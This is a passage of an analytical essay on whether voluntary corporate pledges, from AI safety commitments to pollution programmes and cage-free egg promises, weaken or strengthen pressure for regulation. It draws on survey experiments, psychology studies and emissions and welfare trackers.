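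However, Kim and colleagues tested only the public. They acknowledge that their results show little about whether voluntary efforts help a company lobby regulators, or persuade campaigners to pursue companies instead of laws. The results therefore don't contradict the evidence, which comes from one study, that pledges reduce demand among activists and officials. Activists usually decide whether to organise a campaign, and officials write the rules, so a pledge could weaken the pressure for a law without changing the average voter's mind.

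Unprompted comments provide a rough check. Faunalytics' *Impact Of Corporate Commitments On Public Attitudes* examined 1,617 Facebook comments about cage-free egg pledges by 22 companies. Only three commenters explicitly said the matter was settled, while 369 complained about the timeline, which was often ten years. Complacency may be more common than this suggests, because someone who thinks a problem is solved has little reason to comment. Only 15 of the 127 comments that welcomed the improvement for hens also asked for more. Commenters who wanted further welfare improvements mostly wanted them for hens, not for pigs or chickens raised for meat. If commenters are any guide, an egg pledge makes people think of tightening egg standards more readily than of extending protections to other animals.

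### The missing experiment on AI pledges

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey experiment on whether learning about a voluntary AI pledge changes support for AI regulation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) warns that such pledges can create an illusion of significant action, but it scores companies' conduct and does not measure public opinion.

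The closest experiment is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for governing AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied at random, which made it possible to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

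Safety had by far the largest effect on which proposals people chose. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This difference was about four times the one between government and company rule-making. Participants in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government rules, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, participants overall had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation.

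A gap of about three points suggests that people care much more about what AI rules are for than about who writes them. So an industry pledge that looked serious about safety might satisfy many people. But the participants compared designs for future rules without being told that companies had already promised something, so the experiment can't show how that news would change their answers.

American polling that asked a more direct question found a wider gap. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and asking voters to choose between "required" and "voluntary" draws attention to the difference. Participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's study had to weigh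 who makes the rules alongside two other features.

The same poll contains a result closer to the pre-emption question. When the alternative was data centres built under no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres. When the alternative was a set of standards, only 38% chose the ban. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* notes that the wording of the ban was identical. Demand for a drastic measure depends on what people think will happen without it. But a voluntary promise might not reduce support for a ban the way a set of standards did. The fall could also come from people who had always preferred a middle course and had chosen the ban only because they weren't offered one.

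A pledge might change what people demand mainly by making AI seem less dangerous. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in AI companies no longer significantly predicted support for stronger regulation once the analysis included perceived risk from AI. Its survey measured existing attitudes and didn't try to increase trust, so it can't establish the order of cause and effect. Still, the result suggests that an experiment should measure perceived risk as well as support for a law. Researchers could use the White House accord of September 2026, in which several leading developers accepted modest duties together, as a test case. They could describe it to only some participants, vary the number of signatories, and ask about both a moderate law and a strict one.

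### Whether agreeing once makes people agree again

The experiments so far concern people who watch a company make a promise. Campaigners also hope that a first promise will make the company itself easier to persuade, and the best-known evidence for this comes from experiments on individuals. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested the foot-in-the-door effect in two experiments.

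In the first experiment, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, to answer a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their house, going through the cupboards and listing every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received only the large request. Another group had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them. In that group 33% agreed to the visit, but with 36 women in each group, the difference between 33% and 22% could easily be chance. So the clear effect came from answering the questions, and only agreeing to answer them had much less effect. If companies behaved similarly, a pledge would make further steps more likely only after the company had begun to carry it out.

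The second experiment tested whether the two requests had to be alike. Researchers asked householders to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns, and 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed. Among people who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks before, 76% agreed. When the first request had involved a different topic, a different task or both, between 47% and 48% agreed, even though a different person made the second request. A small request on one subject apparently made people more willing to help with another.

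Later researchers found smaller effects. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 217 results from studies in which people did something good and then had another chance to behave well or badly. In foot-in-the-door studies with requests to help others, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, this would raise agreement from 22% to about 39%. On the same scale, the effect was about 0.75 in the soap experiment, and the largest effect in the sign experiment was about 1.5.

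Direct repeats of the original procedure have been even less successful. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes tests in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. The technique probably works on average, but success in one place and decade does not reliably predict success in another.

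### The risk that a good deed becomes an excuse

Moral licensing is the rival prediction that people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards. In 2001, Benoît Monin, who later worked on the pre-emption experiments with Malhotra and Tomz, joined Dale Miller in publishing the study that made the idea famous. Participants who had the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were later more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in a hypothetical hiring decision. The effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations.

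Ferguson and colleagues report that a project that repeated the study at many sites found an effect of only 0.15. Xiao and colleagues (2024) repeated it again in *Licensing via Credentials*, following a preregistered plan. FORRT's online record of replications lists the result as a failure in its entry *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*.

Two earlier meta-analyses estimated the average moral licensing effect at a little over 0.3, but they included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing. Kuper and Bott reanalysed the same data in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* and found that the true average was probably much smaller, and possibly zero.

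Ferguson and colleagues avoided this selection by including studies regardless of what the original researchers had predicted. They found a licensing effect of 0.25, but only where the second act was bad, such as cheating. They found no reliable tendency for people who had done one good thing to do less of another, such as giving to charity. This matters for judging pledges because the experiments give little support to the fear that someone who has done one good thing will refuse the next request, and somewhat more to the fear that the first good deed will excuse misconduct elsewhere. Foot-in-the-door and licensing could both apply to the same person, who might agree to a second good cause and also feel entitled to cut corners at work.

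*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found stronger licensing when other people could observe the participants. The proposed explanation is that a good deed protects a person's reputation. This fits companies better than an explanation based on private feelings, because a company makes its pledge in public and has a reputation to protect.

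### Why boards may not behave like householders

A common explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect is that people infer what they are like from what they have done. Someone who has put up a small sign starts to see herself as a person who supports road safety. But a company has no single self-image to change. The executive who approved the first promise may have left by the time campaigners return, and the board that considers a second promise may see the first mainly as an expense.

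The householders in Palo Alto also had no reason to expect a second request, and none of them asked a lawyer to limit what the small sign implied. Companies usually have reason to expect one. A legal department can advise against an egg pledge because it thinks the pledge will lead to demands about chickens or pigs, so the prospect of a ratchet may prevent the first step. It can also write the promise narrowly, with a final date and no mention of related subjects, to make the next demand easier to refuse.

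Companies also have more to lose by agreeing. Having strangers in the kitchen for two hours is unpleasant, but it doesn't threaten a householder's livelihood or help a competitor. Agreeing to a second request may cost a company many times as much as the first, and managers have time to calculate the cost. A change in attitude that persuades 17 more people in every hundred to accept a nuisance might have no effect on a decision that depends on whether rivals will do the same.

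A first pledge may still change a company, because managers take part in the decision and some may come to believe in the programme they run. Dana and Nadler cite research which found that companies that activists had targeted sometimes became more receptive to later challenges. A change in attitude could explain this, but the companies may also have hired staff to deal with activists or learned that resisting them was expensive. Either would make a second concession easier even if nobody at the company felt differently about the cause.

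## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes

Pollution records give more direct evidence of how companies behave after making a promise than experiments on householders do. Since 1987, American factories that handle large quantities of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their releases each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers have used these reports to compare programme members with other firms.

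### Why joiners are hard to compare

Suppose members of a programme cut their emissions by 30% and non-members cut theirs by 20%. The programme may have caused the 10-point difference. But if the members had planned to cut by 30% anyway, the programme had no effect, and if they ran old plants and would otherwise have cut by only 5%, it caused 25 points of the reduction. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Coglianese and Nash (2016) note that firms join because they are sensitive to regulators, competitors and public opinion, and that this sensitivity also shapes what they do afterwards.

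The simplest remedy for this selection bias is to compare firms in the same line of business with similar size and past pollution. This can't account for anything missing from the records, such as a manager's plans. Researchers can also compare each firm with itself before and after joining, a method called fixed effects. This removes lasting differences between firms, but only firms that join or leave during the study contribute evidence. A third method uses an instrumental variable, which makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its pollution. A good instrumental variable removes the bias but is hard to find.

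### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, suited this kind of study because many chemical firms did not belong to the trade association that required it. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Firms assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far it stood above or below that level. They then compared yearly improvement at member and non-member firms, allowing for size, past pollution, how far the firm specialised in chemicals, and how well known it was. (They measured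 the last of these by asking business students which company names and brands they recognised.)

Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. With fixed effects, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that membership did harm, but they were more confident that it didn't help.

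Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, thought even this was hard to establish from the earlier data, because few plants had changed their membership status and the figures on changes in output were unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of new output to old as 0.8, 8 or 80.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to estimate how membership of Responsible Care affected pollution. One of its instruments for membership was the situation of a firm's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the whole company has more reason to join, but that pressure does not directly clean up a plant in Louisiana. The paper found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%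 compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of progress.

The instrument fails if Dow applies in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, and the programme was partly meant to spread such lessons. But that would make members' plants look cleaner, so it can't explain an increase. The size of the effect is less certain. In the earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, there was also no average reduction, but an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee appeared in only some versions of the analysis.

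King and Lenox suggest that membership could make a firm worse because a shared code makes firms look alike. Critics then have more trouble identifying the worst polluters, and a firm that feels safe from criticism can put less effort into reducing pollution. This would be a clear case of cover, although neither study observed managers making that choice.

### The 33/50 programme

The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, according to the agency's *The 33/50 Program*. When the EPA ended the programme in 1996, it announced that emissions had fallen by half.

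Measuring cuts from 1988 made the result look better, because the agency did not launch the programme until 1990. A company that emitted 100 tonnes in 1988, 75 when it joined in 1991 and 65 in 1995 could report a cut of 35%, although it had cut only 13% since joining.

Coglianese and Nash describe four attempts to estimate the programme's effect. Khanna and Damon credited participation with a reduction of about 28% over the first three years. Innes and Sam also found a reduction, mainly in 1991 and 1992. Vidovic and Khanna concluded that firms had made most of the cuts before the programme started and had joined to claim credit for them. Gamper-Rabindran found that the effect varied by industry. Among chemical companies, the apparent benefit disappeared once she left out two ozone-depleting substances that firms had to phase out anyway under the Montreal Protocol. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado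 (2013) note a similar split over voluntary pollution programmes in general, with some researchers considering them quite effective and others finding them ineffective or even counter-productive.

Even if 33/50 did reduce pollution, it is weak evidence for what a pledge achieves when no regulation is expected, because the EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of the programme's 17 chemicals. A company that expected the rules could join, make the cuts at its own pace and receive public recognition for them. Members also had fewer inspections and enforcement actions, although the programme had not promised this.

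### Early and late joiners in Climate Challenge

Climate Challenge was a voluntary programme of the 1990s in which American electricity companies set goals for their greenhouse gas emissions. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies' trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, argued that these efforts made regulation unnecessary. Studies that Coglianese and Nash reviewed found no difference in emission cuts between participants and non-participants.

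A programme's average effect may conceal differences between early and late joiners. If half the members cut emissions by 4% more than outsiders and the other half by 4% less, the programme would appear to have no effect. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that early joiners were more likely to cooperate in substance and late joiners more likely to cooperate only symbolically. They attribute this to the different pressures on the two groups.

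A working-paper version of *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* has a subtitle questioning whether the late joiners are "the free riders". Once the first companies have given an industry a good reputation, others can share it by signing up, which costs much less than cutting emissions. The later signatures may therefore have changed little, so a growing list of signatories is poor evidence of a ratchet. The AI pledges of 2023 also allow a comparison of early and late joiners, because companies joined in successive groups.

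This pattern does not hold in every programme. King and Lenox found that firms that joined Responsible Care after 1990 differed little from existing members, at least in size, pollution and visibility.

### How typical these cases are

Coglianese and Nash conclude that most voluntary environmental programmes have small or undetectable effects. Gains from Climate Wise, an EPA climate programme, lasted two years at most. Factories certified to ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, were out of compliance with the law for an average of only one week less than other factories.

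A programme's total effect also depends on how many firms join. Performance Track, the EPA's flagship programme, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Even if every member had halved its pollution, the national total would have fallen by less than 0.2%, assuming members were of average size. Programmes with the best rewards tend to attract the fewest members, because governments set demanding entry conditions for them. Despite such conditions, the EPA's own inspectors found that some Performance Track members exceeded their sector's average for violations and toxic releases.

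The more successful programmes usually had a public authority behind them. King and Lenox cite the safety institute that American nuclear operators set up. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Researchers attribute the success of Chile's agreements with industry to a fairly strong regulator and to clear targets, deadlines and penalties. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when mandatory rules are a real possibility. This supports the bargaining models in which a credible threat of law produces stricter terms, but it also means that some of the programmes' success is due to the threat.

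### Carbon targets and government goals

Selection makes it hard to measure the effect of corporate carbon targets. Most earlier studies relied on a voluntary survey, so companies chose both whether to set a target and whether to report it. The survey missed more than half of the companies with targets in recent years. Aldy and colleagues instead searched the public reports of 2,986 companies, which make up about 98% of the value of the American stock market, for targets announced between 2000 and 2024. About 1,000 companies had set one by 2024, and 676 had promised to bring their net emissions to zero.

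Company targets often mirrored what governments had announced. Few companies had promised net-zero emissions before the Paris climate conference of 2015, and the number rose most sharply soon after the Biden administration set a national net-zero goal. Some companies also based their internal carbon price on a government's. The power company AES, for instance, used $5 a tonne because that was the tax on its plants in Chile. If a carbon tax will make it worthwhile for a company to cut emissions from 100 to 70, the company can announce 70 as a voluntary target and do nothing extra to meet it.

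In a preliminary study, Aldy and colleagues tested whether companies' emissions targets are associated with lower emissions. They followed 257 factories and refineries owned by 35 companies from 2011 to 2023, using fixed effects for facilities and years. Emissions were about 0.2% lower once the owner had a target, but the margin of error ran from roughly a 7% fall to a 7% rise. They also found no clear effect in the same data from California's carbon market, which is legally binding and puts a price on emissions. The test was probably too weak to detect even an effect large enough to be useful.

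The timing suggests that policy often comes before companies' pledges, at least if policy includes national goals as well as binding laws. The electricity company AEP promised in the 2000s to cut emissions by about 4%, then by 10%, and by 2018 was promising 80% by 2050. It later moved the 80% cut forward to 2030 and added a net-zero goal for 2050. American national goals became stricter over much of the same period, so what looks like a ratchet may be AEP responding to each new goal rather than building on its own first promise.

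If policy drives pledges, pledges should weaken when policy weakens, and some evidence suggests they do. The Trump administration abandoned the national net-zero goal, and in 2025 PepsiCo postponed its own from 2040 to 2050. The French oil company TotalEnergies said in 2026 that current public policies were inadequate for it to go ahead with a net-zero plan. Constellation Energy had made its target "subject to policy support and technology advancements" from the start.

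However, two trends can rise together without one causing the other. Activists may have pushed governments and companies at the same time, and early company targets may have persuaded some politicians that a national goal was realistic. Aldy and colleagues leave open whether targets come before or after real efforts to cut emissions.

### Cage-free pledges in 44 countries

In animal welfare, the most ambitious attempt to separate the effects of pledges from those of laws is *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023), a study for the research group Rethink Priorities. It covers 44 countries from 2006 to 2018. The outcome is the percentage of a country's laying hens in cage-free housing, and the main explanatory variable is the number of cage-free commitments companies had made there to date.

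Mendez and Peacock controlled for legal bans on cages and for bird deaths in avian flu outbreaks. Outbreaks matter because farmers who have lost their flocks may switch to cage-free housing when they restock. After the American outbreak of 2014 and 2015, the price gap between ordinary and cage-free eggs also narrowed, which made cage-free eggs easier to sell. Mendez and Peacock also accounted for worldwide changes from year to year and for lasting differences between countries. Without the last adjustment, a country with a long-standing taste for free-range eggs could make pledges look more effective than they were.

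On average, each additional commitment in a country was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in its cage-free share (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). Mendez and Peacock give the example of Canada, where companies made 16 commitments in 2017. At that rate, those commitments would be associated with a rise of 0.56 points, or nearly 147,000 hens.

The estimate depends on the type of model:

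| Version of the analysis | Points per commitment | Points per 100 commitments | Points from a cage law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 0.035 | 3.5 | 0.04, not significant |
| Model adjusted for missing years, 34 countries | 0.028 | 2.8 | 0.14, not significant |
| Straight-line model | 0.014, not significant | 1.4 | 5.2 |

The preferred model accounts for the fact that a share must lie between zero and 100%, which is a good reason to favour it over a straight line. But the estimated effect of a law changes from almost nothing to 5.2 percentage points between models, so the data cannot show whether pledges or laws have more effect. The study also grouped bans on all cages with weaker laws, such as the European Union's, that still allowed larger cages with perches and nests.

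Multiplying 0.035 points by 100 commitments assumes that the commitments caused the change, that the hundredth did as much as the first, and that the country is typical. It also counts a pledge from McDonald's the same as one from a small restaurant chain. The average count in the data was only about 11, though a few countries had far more. The highest count, probably the American total, was 416, which would correspond to 14.6 points. Using an earlier American model, Sarek estimated that pledges accounted for between 2.1 and 10 points from 2005 to 2018, so multiplication may exaggerate the effect where pledges are numerous.

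Causation could also run the other way, if companies pledge once farmers have begun to convert their barns. Mendez and Peacock tested for this by using campaigners' public pressure on companies as an instrument, and found no sign of reverse causation. But the test was imprecise, and it is valid only if campaigners don't pick countries where farms are already changing. The study had no data on egg prices, and this omission might make pledges look more effective than they were. It also ended before most of the 2020 to 2025 deadlines had passed, which would make pledges look less effective. Mendez and Peacock's moderate confidence in the result seems fair for the direction of the effect but too high for its exact size.

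### Whether one pledge leads to another

All these studies measure conduct, such as tonnes of chemicals or the share of hens outside cages. With few exceptions, they don't record whether a company made a second promise. A firm that met its 33/50 goal would count as a success whether it then refused any further commitments or accepted much stricter ones. The comparisons can also miss effects on firms that didn't join. If a programme draws attention to those firms and they clean up too, it will look less effective than it was.

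The carbon data come closest to a record of successive pledges. Many companies began with an intensity target, which limits emissions per unit of output and lets total emissions rise as the business grows. Aldy and colleagues found that 26% of these companies later announced a target for total emissions. Nobody has shown how many similar companies set a total target without an intensity target first, so we can't conclude from this figure that the first promise led to the second.

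Of the companies with an emission target, 83% revised at least one before its deadline. About 15% of revisions made the target level stricter, 42% made it weaker and 44% left it unchanged. Those figures probably overstate how much companies weakened their targets, because companies often brought the target year forward, especially when they kept the same level. For example, replacing an 80% cut by 2050 with a 50% cut by 2030 weakens the level but sets an earlier deadline. Even so, the figures are evidence against the idea that a published target is hard to reverse.

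Responsible Care eventually became more binding. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, it began requiring independent certification of every participant in 2005, sixteen years after it started. Andrew King has written, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report found his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme. When they published their study, the two noted that the industry was already moving towards outside verification, so the study can't have been the only cause. But if it did help, the programme became stricter partly because outsiders had shown that the original promise wasn't working, and they could show this only because the law required every factory to report its emissions.

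## Tracked pledges on cage-free eggs and chicken welfare

American food companies have no comparable duty to report how they source their eggs. Campaign groups have therefore built public trackers that list each company's promise, its deadline and any progress it has announced. The trackers also cover broader promises about chickens raised for meat, so they offer a rare chance to see whether one pledge leads to another.

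### How campaigners won the egg pledges

Starting in the late 1990s, some animal advocates made specific demands whose results they could measure, according to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, helps fund the campaigns. Aaron Ross of The Humane League concluded that "smashing a window was not going to stop factory farming". The cage-free demand suited the new approach because it concerned one practice that most people could picture, and a company could meet it by changing what it bought.

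Campaigners targeted buyers more than farmers because a few buyers had a lot of power. The four largest American food retailers have increased their market share from 13% to 33% since 1990. *Tactics In Practice*, by Faunalytics, explains that farmers rarely rebuild their barns unless customers require it. A promise from one large chain could therefore change many farms.

Campaigners usually began with private meetings and offers of help, such as introductions to suppliers. If a company refused, they turned to protests, shareholder resolutions, bad publicity or pressure on its business partners. *Corporate Campaigns*, an analysis written for animal advocates, calls this "a form of extortion". By its estimate, successful campaigns and scandals take 1% to 5% off a company's value. For the American grocery industry, valued at $750 billion, that would be a loss of $7.5 billion to $37.5 billion,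 while converting the country's egg farms to cage-free would cost about $6 billion. The comparison probably exaggerates the campaigners' power, because it assumes they could damage every grocer at once and because the underlying studies mostly examined high-profile cases.

Each pledge also helped to win the next. When Target joined in January 2016, Josh Balk of the Humane Society told Fortune (2016) that nothing persuaded a company more than hearing that "its competitors are doing it and they are not". Burger King had already promised to finish switching by 2017 and Denny's by 2026, while Costco had set no date. Most companies eventually settled on 2025. Faunalytics notes that many chose a deadline under pressure or copied a common one, without working out how long the change would take.

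The timing suggests that campaigns caused many of these pledges. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, found in 2018 that many large companies had announced pledges right after a campaign targeted them. Some companies announced their pledges jointly with an animal group, and new pledges stopped when campaigning paused. But nobody has compiled a full record of which companies campaigners approached and which they didn't. Without one, it is hard to tell how many companies would have made pledges anyway because of their customers or rivals.

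### How far cage-free farming has spread

By August 2025, more than 3,400 companies had promised to use only cage-free eggs, by Coefficient Giving's count. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reported just over 2,750 the same month. The two counts may treat subsidiaries or regional pledges differently, but by either one, coverage has grown greatly since the early campaigns.

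The share of American hens that are cage-free rose from 6% in 2015 to 46%, according to Faunalytics. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, put the share a decade earlier at about 13%, which would make the rise closer to 32 points than 40. 112.ua's *Why US Supermarkets Are Delaying the Cage-Free Egg Revolution*, citing Vox, gives 47.7% for early 2026.

This is a large change in conduct, but smaller than the pledges required. One researcher estimated that 75% of American hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to meet their pledges. If the share started at 6%, it had risen by 40 of the necessary 69 percentage points, or 58%. If it started at 13%, it had risen by 33 of the necessary 62, or 53%. State laws probably account for some of that progress, although the 44-country study linked pledges to more cage-free housing even after allowing for such laws.

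Cage-free barns may outlast the pledges that led to them. At the poultry industry's largest trade show in 2024, almost all the makers of hen housing Bollard asked said they no longer sold new cages in North America or Europe. The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) adds that American producers have reported no plans for new caged farms since 2021. However, Faunalytics describes a trade that sends cages banned in Europe to countries without a ban, including some in Africa.

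### What the fulfilment rates measure

The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups, found that by July 2025 companies had met 92% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2024. They did worse on the many pledges due in 2025, though Sarfas had thought the earlier record boded well for them. According to Faunalytics, in February 2026 companies had met 93% of the pledges due by 2024 but only 64% of all those due by 2025.

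Two months after the deadline, companies had probably met about a third of the pledges due in 2025. The 64% is higher because it includes the older pledges. If 1,147 pledges were due by 2024 and another 1,000 in 2025, companies would have met about 1,067 of the older pledges (93%) and about 1,374 of all 2,147 (64%). That leaves about 307 of the pledges due in 2025, or 31%. This is an estimate because Faunalytics gives the number due in 2025 only as "more than 1,000". If it was 1,116, the number Animal Charity Evaluators counted, the rate would be 34%.

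Some of the rest may be late. The 92% also includes companies that finished late, since one that had promised to finish in 2024 could finish in mid-2025 and still count. When Betts presented the figure online, a reader pointed out that the previous year's figure, 89%, had an April cut-off, so the new one allowed three more months. Betts replied that the rate would have risen with an April cut-off too. Companies that expected an easy change may also have chosen early deadlines, which could explain some of the difference between early and late deadlines.

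The same reader suggested weighting companies by the number of hens that supply them. If nine restaurant chains, each supplied by 1 million hens, kept their promises and one grocer supplied by 30 million did not, the fulfilment rate would be 90% by company but only 23% by hens. The real figures could well be skewed in the same way, because supermarkets sell more than half of America's eggs and several of the largest chains missed their targets.

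Counting only the companies that have met their pledges can also hide progress. A company is counted only when it announces that all its eggs are cage-free, so one that has reached 95% is treated the same as one that never started. Bollard and Buckland estimated in mid-2025 that Walmart, Kroger, Target and four other companies that were behind or had gone quiet were each selling or using at least 25% cage-free eggs. Together, the seven companies kept more than 30 million hens out of cages. Bollard and Buckland acknowledged that this may have been mainly because seven states did not let shops sell any other eggs.

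### Conditions, delays and withdrawals

When Walmart announced its 2025 cage-free egg goal in April 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that the goal would depend on "available supply, affordability and customer demand". This is an *escape clause*, which lets a company relax a promise under stated conditions. A later version of Walmart's *Animal Welfare* page also made the goal "subject to regulatory changes". On the current page, Walmart calls the goal an "aspiration" that it did not achieve. Cage-free eggs made up 30.4% of Walmart's American shell egg sales in its 2026 financial year, up from about 20% in October 2022, when Food Processing's *Walmart, Kroger Fall Behind on Cage-Free Egg Pledges* (2022) reported that the company was unlikely to reach its goal.

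A large retailer can influence all three of the original conditions. Bollard and Buckland found that in mid-2025 a dozen cage-free eggs cost American producers about 19 cents more than a dozen caged eggs, but the cheapest cage-free dozen at a Target in Chicago cost shoppers $1.70 more. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the price of caged eggs in Chicago. A shop that charges $1.70 extra is partly responsible if few customers buy the eggs. These prices came from a few shops during an outbreak of bird flu, so the usual gap may be smaller.

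Bird flu reduced the supply of caged eggs more than that of cage-free eggs. In a survey of large American producers published in January 2025, 49% expected no shortage of cage-free eggs that year or the next, and most of the others expected only brief shortages. Fox News reports that Chick-fil-A still cites the disease as a reason it may miss its 2026 deadline. Bollard and Buckland say the chain had made little progress before the outbreak.

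Other companies have postponed their deadlines, lowered their targets or excluded some regions from their pledges. Bohrson (2026), in *Atlanta and Chicago Press Kroger to Restore Its Cage-Free Commitment*, describes Kroger's 2022 retreat from its pledge. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from animal advocates, covers ten international companies that had promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 but had not confirmed doing so in Asia.

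| Company | Original promise for 2025 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Kroger | All eggs cage-free | 70% by 2030 |
| Ahold Delhaize (American supermarkets) | All eggs cage-free | All eggs by 2032 |
| Unilever | All eggs worldwide | No longer aims for 100% worldwide, but reports 100% in Europe and North America |
| Kraft Heinz | All eggs worldwide | All eggs in Europe and North America only |
| Sodexo | All eggs worldwide | As late as 2035 where supply is still developing |

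The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels were in line with its egg pledge in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. The American figure needs care because it includes hotels that serve no eggs. Kraft Heinz narrowed its policy in September 2026, a year after a campaigners' report commended it, as Burrows describes in *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments*. A company that trackers rate well one year may therefore weaken its pledge the next. In *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, the Humane League accuses Unilever and five other global brands, including Aldi Süd and Wyndham, of abandoning their commitments, and says some quietly removed deadlines from their websites.

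Food manufacturers have done better than grocers on cage-free pledges. Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey's all say that every egg they use is now cage-free, according to The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026). To go cage-free, a grocer has to stop selling its cheapest eggs, while a manufacturer can use fewer eggs or replace them with another ingredient, and its customers never see the price of the eggs.

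A broken pledge can still be useful to campaigners. In December 2024 Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, postponed its cage-free deadline from 2025 to 2032. Animal groups campaigned against it for a year, and in March 2026 Humane World Action Fund (2026) announced that the company had made a new commitment. The final date was still 2032, but the company now aimed to be 75% cage-free in 2026 and 85% in 2028. Mercy For Animals' *Ahold Delhaize Announces Accountability Roadmap for Cage-Free Transition* lists annual public reports and signs in every shop among the terms. The campaign thus won a promise that outsiders can check well before 2032. In July 2026 Mercy For Animals began pressing Kroger to restore its original goal.

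### From eggs to meat chickens

For commitments to ratchet up, a company must take on further duties as well as keep its first promise. The obvious candidate for those duties is the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of demands that animal groups drew up together in the mid-2010s. A company that signs it promises to give chickens more space and more stimulating surroundings, to use slower-growing breeds and a less painful method of slaughter, and to have an outside auditor check the results. The breed matters because the usual birds grow so fast that many develop heart and leg problems.

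More than 410 companies have signed these pledges in Europe, according to Poultry World's *European ChickenTrack 2025*, and more than 350 commitments worldwide have a 2026 deadline. Egg pledges clearly did not stop companies from promising more. It is less clear that they made companies more willing to do so, because the same groups ran both campaigns. A fair test would compare companies that made egg pledges with similar companies that did not.

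Companies have been much slower to carry out the chicken promises.

| | Cage-free eggs | Better Chicken Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | One | Five |
| Most common deadline | 2025 | 2026 |
| Pledges due by 2025 that companies had met by February 2026 | 64% | 6% |
| The same rate in Europe | 70% | 35% |
| Extra production cost | At least 8% to 19% | 6% to 22% |

Faunalytics, which gathered these figures, also found that 76% of the companies with chicken pledges due by 2025 had published no progress. If every company that met its pledge announced it, about a quarter of the companies that reported progress had met theirs. The worldwide rate reflects North America more than Europe. Companies had met only 1% of the North American pledges due by 2025, so if nearly all the pledges came from these two regions, only about 15% were European. Many European companies set 2026 deadlines, so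 they are not yet included in the figure.

The cost ranges in the table overlap, so cost alone can't explain the gap between eggs and chickens. But eggs are a minor ingredient for many of the companies that pledged, whereas KFC sells mostly chicken, so a similar percentage increase raises KFC's total costs much more. Slower-growing birds also eat more before slaughter and need more land, and farms that raise them produce less meat.

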